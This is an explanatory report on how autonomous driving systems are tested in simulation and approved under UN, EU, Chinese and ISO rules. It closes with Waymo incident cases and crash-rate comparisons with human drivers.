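*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, published in 2025, separates the causes better, using a small robot car and a digital copy of it. It tested two driving systems, one that steered from camera images and one that detected obstacles by laser. Each drove in reality, in full simulation, and in two mixed setups. In the first, the real car moved but received simulated sensor data. In the second, the real car's sensor data included virtual objects. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car leaving the road.

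| System and layout | Reality | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, virtual objects added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Laser, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Laser, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
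| Laser, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

The simulator gave the wrong result in both rooms for the camera system, which had trained on real images from the first room. In reality, the system handled the hard layout in the first room and failed in the new room. In simulation, it failed on the hard layout and succeeded in the new room. A tester who used these simulated runs to measure the generalisation gap would have concluded that the system drove better in the unfamiliar room. The researchers think the change of surroundings made the system fail in reality, and that the simulator's unchanging visuals didn't reproduce that change.

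When the researchers gave the laser system the exact positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs of the hard layout in reality as well as in simulation. Its failures in reality had therefore come from detecting obstacles badly.

The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. The radius of its left turns was 45% too small, and its stopping distance was about 12% too short. Using the real car with simulated sensors removed the steering error, but the camera system still failed all five runs of the hard layout. The system's observations therefore mattered more than the car's motion. This may not apply to full-sized cars, because 12% of the braking distance is 2 cm at the model car's speed but about 5 m at 100 km/h on a dry road.

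### Simulators built from recorded streets

Newer simulators reduce errors in appearance by reconstructing real streets from recordings. Many use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs and can render it from new viewpoints. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the driving software openpilot, uses AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey, three simulators built from recordings. *In the Driver's Seat* reports that engineers still find it difficult to reproduce materials, reflections and deforming objects this way.

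Traffic in a simulator can be unrealistic even when the images are realistic. In the AlpaSim tests, the other road users repeat their recorded movements, a method called log replay. *DriveE2E* (2025) rebuilds 15 real junctions inside CARLA and uses 800 recorded traffic scenarios. It also uses log replay, to preserve how people really behaved, but those people were responding to a different car from the one being tested.

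Checks of these simulators can also miss the situations where errors are most likely. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) evaluates its reconstructed scenes by how accurately three policies predict motion in an open-loop test, and finds very similar errors. But the camera stays on the recorded path in such a test. When a policy swerves round an obstacle, it leaves that path, and the simulator has to estimate views that the original camera never recorded.

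*DREAM* (2026) tested three robot-arm policies on two tasks, putting a block into a bowl and packing fruit, both in reality and in a reconstructed simulator. The simulator ranked the policies correctly on both tasks but mostly understated their success rates by 7 to 14 percentage points. A developer could have used it to choose the best policy, but not to estimate how often that policy would fail. The result is encouraging for simulating appearance and physics, but the tasks had no traffic, so they didn't test the simulation of other drivers.

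### Looking realistic and estimating risk

A simulator can score well on realism and still give the wrong failure rate. Suppose it reproduces 999 of every 1,000 scenarios perfectly, but in the remaining one it leaves out the glare that hides a pedestrian. Its average realism will still be excellent by any measure. If the policy fails only in the glare, its failure rate is one in 1,000 on the road and zero in the simulator.

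Researchers seldom measure directly whether results in simulation hold on real roads. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed, 107 compared sensor data or perception, and only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. A difference in images matters for a test only if it changes what the policy does and that change turns a pass into a failure. Lambertenghi and colleagues want experiments that trace the effects of such differences from sensor data through the policy's actions to safety outcomes, using the same driving system and matching scenarios in simulation and on real roads.

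Zhao and colleagues propose a measure that ignores appearance and compares failure rates, which they call risk-estimation fidelity. Let $\hat\theta^r$ be the failure probability per scenario (pfs) estimated from real tests, and $\hat\theta^s$ the estimate from simulated ones. The simulator reaches a fidelity of $(\epsilon, \alpha)$ if

$$\Pr\big(|\hat\theta^s - \hat\theta^r| < \epsilon\big) > 1 - \alpha$$

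With $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the two estimates have to agree to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. Writing $\theta^s$ and $\theta^r$ for the true rates in the simulator and on the road, the difference between the estimates has three parts:

$$\hat\theta^s - \hat\theta^r = (\hat\theta^s - \theta^s) + (\theta^s - \theta^r) + (\theta^r - \hat\theta^r)$$

The first and last parts are sampling errors, which shrink with more tests. The middle part is the simulator's bias, and running more simulations does not reduce it.

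In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The calculated chance that the two rates are within 2 percentage points of each other is 83%, which is too low, so the simulator fails. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises the chance to 91%, still too low. The developers then improve the simulator, and it just passes, with 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%). They run 50,000 more scenarios and get a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% range of 2.69 to 2.98%.

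That narrow range applies only to the simulator. The 500 road scenarios are compatible with a near-miss rate on real roads from 1.8 to 5.0%, and the 50,000 simulated scenarios don't narrow that estimate. Quoting the simulator's range as the car's real near-miss rate would overstate the precision about tenfold.

Rare failures are a bigger problem. If a policy fails in one of 10,000 real scenarios, 500 road tests have a 95% chance of containing no failure. The road results would then perfectly match those from a simulator in which the policy never fails. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that similar failure rates can come from different failures. For example, the policy might miss pedestrians at night on the road but mishandle cars cutting in when tested in the simulator. The rates would then stop matching if the car moved to a city with more pedestrians.

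The measure also treats missed hazards and false alarms alike, although Zhao and colleagues regard missed hazards as far worse. It seems most useful for rejecting bad simulators. To show that a simulator is good, Zhao and colleagues want to combine test results with evidence about its physical models and how its developers built it.

### Qualifying a simulator under ISO/PAS 34506

ISO/PAS 34506, published on 7 October 2026, sets out a scheme for qualifying virtual test environments, the simulators and related software used to evaluate automated driving systems (ISO, 2026). The specification calls for several kinds of evidence. The July draft covered both open-loop and closed-loop testing.

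According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the scheme assesses the simulator's performance, how it is developed, and how testers use it. For the braking policy, evidence of performance could be a comparison of simulated and measured stopping distances. Evidence about development could include where the tyre data came from and whether anyone repeats the comparison after a software update. Evidence about use could show that testers don't test braking on snow with a tyre model checked only on dry roads. The specification can support an application under UN Regulation No. 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements.

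Assessing all three makes sense because comparisons with reality can cover only a small number of scenarios. A sound development process gives some reason to trust the simulator in scenarios that fall between the ones compared, and rules on use discourage testers from using it far outside that range. But a careful process can still produce a wrong model, especially of something the developers never thought to measure.

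Wagner and colleagues argue that nobody can validate a simulator as a whole. Testers can verify it locally by reproducing a real drive and then varying it slightly. For braking, it is fairly clear what counts as a slight change. If simulated and real stopping distances agree at 40 and 60 km/h on the same road, they should agree at 50. There is no comparable rule for perception. A simulator may correctly reproduce how a policy responds to a pedestrian, but not how it responds when there is a litter bin beside the pedestrian.

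Many of the scenarios that testers most want to simulate are the hardest to check against real driving. A head-on approach at 130 km/h is too dangerous to stage with people in both cars, and if nobody has recorded a hazard, there are no real data to compare with the simulation. A simulation that matches reality in a hundred ordinary scenarios provides only weak evidence that it is accurate in cases like these.

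Qualifying a simulator also doesn't guarantee that it will suit the next policy. A developer who had checked the model car's simulator in the new room with only the laser system could have shown an assessor good results without knowing that the camera system would fail there.

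## What do approval rules accept as proof, and what has driving on public roads shown?

An authority that decides whether to allow vehicles before they go on the road can't yet know their real crash rate, so it has to accept another kind of proof. Under the newest rules, the manufacturer argues that its vehicle is safe, an authority checks samples of the evidence, and the manufacturer keeps monitoring the vehicle after sale. These rules specify fairly few tests in advance.

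### Two UN rules, neither yet binding

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved two sets of rules for automated driving systems, which do all the driving while switched on. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement based on type approval, in which an authority checks a vehicle type before anyone may sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The two regulations have the same technical requirements.

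Regulation 185 is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the parties to the 1958 agreement in a notification dated 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months of that notification, a period that ends on 30 January 2027. If adopted, it enters into force the same day, but not for a country that has objected or has chosen to start later. (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave "roughly one month" in June, which doesn't fit this procedure.)

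GTR 26 dates from 24 June 2026. Twelve parties voted for it, including China, the EU, Japan and the US, and three abstained, according to the session reports in *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. GTR 26 doesn't change any country's law by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party should start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and give written notice if it finds that it can't.

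In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley Austin says the US will almost certainly not copy the text of GTR 26 into its regulations, because federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and GTR 26 is neither in the usual sense.

### The safety case

Both UN texts centre on a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. For the policy that brakes for a stationary car at a TTC of 1.2 s, one claim might be that it never hits a stationary vehicle within its ODD. The argument would be that it always starts braking early enough, and the evidence would be simulated approaches, stopping distances measured on a track, and records of real drives.

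That argument fails if the ODD includes slippery roads, no matter how many tests the policy has passed on dry ones. The manufacturer can improve the policy or exclude slippery roads from the ODD. Excluding them is cheaper, but the car then needs a reliable way to recognise a slippery road before it has to brake on one.

The performance requirements are mostly qualitative. For example, a system must not cause a collision and must detect and respond to whatever matters for driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Japan's delegate told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. By contrast, UN Regulation No. 157 gives formulas for three critical scenarios.

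The same difference appears in how the rules define a good driver. Regulation 157 specifies its reference driver's reaction time and braking. Under the new rules, a system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but a draft in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* has manufacturers explain how they apply that standard and does not presume that any one approach is better. The same crash could therefore count as unavoidable for one manufacturer and as a failure for another.

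### Who decides what to test?

Approval rules require evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Simulators must meet credibility requirements, and ISO/PAS 34506 can support that part of an application. The approval authority can also demand demonstrations, audits or further tests.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the passages of Regulation 185 on selecting scenarios. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in how strictly people read those passages. The manufacturer must explain how it found scenarios for normal driving, critical situations and system failures. It must also state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it uses to judge coverage of the ODD. Assessors then decide whether simulation, track and road tests together cover enough.

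Road testing is one of the three required kinds of evidence, so Foretellix goes too far in concluding that miles driven are not evidence, though a mileage figure alone would not satisfy the passages it quotes. A weakness in the rules is that the manufacturer proposes both the measure of coverage and the target. The 24 cut-in tests in the earlier example cover 100% of a coarse grid but only 1.6% of a fine one, so an assessor who accepts the coarse grid has already accepted most of the manufacturer's conclusion.

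The authority can also run confirmatory tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed wording in April 2026 to explain how assessors choose them. The choice would depend on the system, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case, and a test could take place inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it. GlobalAutoRegs also records a proposal by SAE, the engineering standards body, that assessors could identify scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request tests of them. Both were proposals for clarifying the rules, so they show the drafters' intent rather than legal requirements.

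An assessor's freedom to look for gaps in the safety case is important. If a manufacturer has never thought of roadworks without cones, its safety case won't include them, and a sample of scenarios drawn only from that safety case can't reveal the omission.

Assessors may have to begin without finished guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as its possible adoption date, about two months after Regulation 185 could enter into force. GlobalAutoRegs also lists at least two rounds of amendments to follow, with final drafts due by January 2029.

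Some basic definitions are also unsettled. In May 2026, experts discussed whether "other road users" should include animals, and some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, but they postponed the decision. The draft already describes animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, so manufacturers would find it hard to ignore animals such as deer under either definition.

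### The European rule and its parking tests

EU Regulation 2022/1426 came earlier and specifies more in advance, including a minimum set of traffic scenarios and their parameters. According to its preamble, automated driving is so complex that the manufacturer's documentation needs to supplement the tests.

According to *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the Commission's research centre, the manufacturer has to show that the system won't increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The scenario requirement is stricter. A system that prevented 100 rear-end crashes but caused 50 extra crashes with pedestrians would meet the overall requirement but not the scenario one. However, the scenario requirement protects people only in scenarios that somebody has listed.

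The approval authority then spot-checks the argument and the validation plans. It picks functions to test on a track and checks the vehicle's behaviour in real traffic, including whether it obeys traffic rules. The authority may use the regulation's scenarios, its own, or both. It also checks how the system reacts to faults and to difficult conditions, such as a hard-to-detect object.

In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added an annex on automated valet parking, in which the car drives itself to and from a parking space. Until then, the EU's small-series scheme had limited driverless vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type per year. The European Commission wanted the annex's extra requirements in place before allowing unlimited numbers of cars with automated parking. These cars may drive at up to 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles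 in their path.

The annex's obstacle tests are unusually concrete. In one, the tester puts an object in the car's path in eight places, including behind a curve, in the middle of a parking space and at the top and bottom of ramps. The car has to stop, then continue once the tester removes the object. Ramps affect what the sensors can see, and going downhill also increases the stopping distance. At 30 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 s and braking of 5 m/s², a car needs 9.4 m to stop on a level floor and about 12 m down a 15% slope.

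In other tests, the tester puts objects beside the path, where the car should adapt its speed, or moves them across it, sometimes from behind an obstruction. The tester also covers a sensor and randomly places objects that the car's particular sensors may struggle to detect, such as ones with little contrast to the background. That last test comes closest to checking how the car handles an unfamiliar obstacle, but the tester still has to know which sensor weaknesses to test.

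The object on the path is the "smallest relevant object", which the manufacturer specifies as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. In principle, a manufacturer whose sensors miss toddlers could specify an object the size of an older child, and the car would pass all eight placements. The general duty to avoid collisions would still apply, so the authority should test with a smaller object.

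The manufacturer selects the relevant scenarios from the annex's list according to the operational design domain (ODD). The authority sets the pass criteria and can demand additional scenarios that belong to the ODD. It can also add conditions to the eight placements.

### China's mandatory standard

China announced its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems in August 2026, effective 1 July 2027. It covers Level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which drive without human input in designated environments, according to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026). Both must be as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver doing the same driving.

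China's national standard requires manufacturers to run simulation, field and road tests during development, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The standard excludes automated parking, the one use for which the EU has just written detailed obstacle tests. China's delegate told the UN forum in January that the standard follows the draft of GTR 26 but adds more detailed provisions. In its summaries, China Daily doesn't report who selects the test scenarios.

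| | Fixed in advance | Chosen by the manufacturer | Chosen by the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | General requirements, few strict tests | Scenarios for the safety case, coverage measure and target | Confirmatory tests |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Minimum set of traffic scenarios | Further scenarios for its own validation | Functions to test on a track, extra scenarios |
| EU parking annex | List of basic tests | Relevant tests from the list, smallest object | Pass criteria, extra scenarios and conditions |
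| China's standard | Three kinds of test | Not specified in the summaries | Not specified in the summaries |

The table has no separate row for GTR 26 because each country decides how to apply it. In countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, a vehicle might go on sale before an authority has chosen any test for it.

A manufacturer can train its system for a fixed test, as with Euro NCAP's published grids. A manufacturer that chooses its own tests knows the system best, but it also gains the most from a pass. An authority can avoid both problems by choosing tests without announcing them, but it can run only a few. Even if those tests were a random sample of traffic, 50 passes without a failure would only put an upper bound of about 6 in 100 on the failure rate, by the $3/n$ rule. Such tests are useful for checking whether the manufacturer reported its evidence honestly and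 whether that evidence is roughly right, but they are too few to measure safety.

### Is approval an experiment on the public?

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the EU's approval process never resolves the uncertainty about how these vehicles will behave, because some of their behaviour emerges only from interactions in an open environment and laboratory tests cannot fully reveal it. Eriksson says regulators have responded by limiting where the system may drive, testing the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead of the workings of its parts, and relying on road tests and monitoring after sale. In Eriksson's view, this last response removes the boundary between testing and use and makes the public the subjects of a continuing experiment.

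Regulators would accept much of that description, but they present monitoring as a strength because the road contains scenarios that nobody put in the library. Under the UN rules, manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* calls a "regulatory feedback loop". DGITM wants experience from driving to supply new scenarios. The motoring federation FIA also regards the rules as a beginning, and its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

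A rough calculation supports both sides. Suppose a fault causes one crash every 10 million km. By the $3/A$ rule, the manufacturer would have to drive 30 million km without a crash to rule out that rate before approval, which is impractical for most test fleets. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving 50,000 km a year, would cover that distance in under five months, but the fault would cause about three crashes in that time, endangering pedestrians and people in other cars who never agreed to take part.

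Eriksson is therefore right that uncertainty remains after approval. Whether this is objectionable depends on the alternative. No practical amount of testing would remove the uncertainty, and keeping these vehicles off the road would also do harm if they turn out to be safer than human drivers. New human drivers also get a licence after one short test, though the comparison isn't quite fair because a fault in a driving policy affects every car that runs it, not just one.

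### A towed truck, school buses and dark traffic signals

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has the longest record of driving without anyone at the wheel. Its cars drove on US roads under US rules, so their failures don't show that UN or EU approval has failed. Waymo trains its system on large amounts of real driving data as well as in simulation, and its cars can send requests for advice to remote staff. The cases below show how deployed vehicles handle unexpected conditions, but not how much simulation contributed to their failures.

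On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo explained in its February 2024 recall announcement that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the two trucks faced different directions. A second human driver would probably not have made the same mistake, but both Waymo cars ran the same software. This also meant that Waymo could repair every copy at once when it recalled the software in 444 vehicles.

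Errors around stopped school buses proved harder to fix. US drivers have to stop when a school bus displays flashing red lights and a stop arm, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove round the front of such a bus and past its stop arm. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Waymo installed a software update by 17 November and issued a software recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. The district reported more illegal passes after the update, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry.

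Stopped school buses are common and foreseeable. They belong in any American scenario library, and Waymo certainly knew the rule. The case undermines the assumption that once testers find a fault, a software change will remove it. The same logical scenario includes buses on the far side of a wide road, buses half hidden by traffic, and stop arms that are just opening, so a repair can work for some concrete scenarios but not others.

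Monitoring can miss this kind of fault too. NHTSA requires companies that operate automated vehicles to report crashes, and in 2026 it sought to renew that requirement in a streamlined form. But the car in Atlanta didn't hit anyone. In Austin, the evidence came largely from cameras on the buses. Under Regulation 185, the value of monitoring will depend on whether a dangerous manoeuvre without a crash counts as an occurrence the manufacturer must report, and on whether the vehicle's software detects it.

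The third case began on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals across much of the city. Waymo's system treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but its cars sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm the decision. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests arrived at once that the replies came late, and stationary cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and announced an update to give its cars information about power cuts.

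A single car tested at one dark traffic signal would probably have passed. If a remote worker takes 20 seconds to answer a request, 30 workers can handle 90 requests a minute. When 120 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 30 a minute, even though each car behaves as it did in the test. Tests from a scenario library will miss this failure unless they also simulate the fleet and its remote workers.

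### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The crash record is much better than these incidents alone suggest. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes per mile with a suspected serious injury or worse. They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. In Waymo's later figures, which cover 127 million miles up to September 2025, the reduction in serious-injury crashes was about 90%.

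Waymo employees carried out the study, but the crash reports are public and the method is careful. It adjusts the human crash rates to the parts of each city where Waymo drives, and allows for unreported minor human crashes. The reduction in serious-injury crashes could be anywhere from 39 to 99%, because there were so few of them, but even 39% would be a substantial improvement.

A study with the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead, covering 25.3 million miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers and 90% lower than for people driving recent models, so better brakes and newer safety equipment explain little of the difference.

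Deaths are still too rare for a comparison, because human drivers would cause only about 1.4 in 127 million miles.

The crash rate is also an average over the driving Waymo chose to do, mostly on city streets in warm places. If a fleet had driven only in Phoenix and Los Angeles, its crash rate would be a poor guide to how safely it would drive in a snowy city.

A low crash rate also does not mean that the school-bus fault is minor. If a car illegally passed a stopped bus once every 100,000 miles and hit a child in one of every 1,000 such passes, the fault would add one crash per 100 million miles. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes over the same distance, so comparing total crash rates would not reveal the fault, but a tester with a bus, a stop arm and a dummy could find it in an afternoon.
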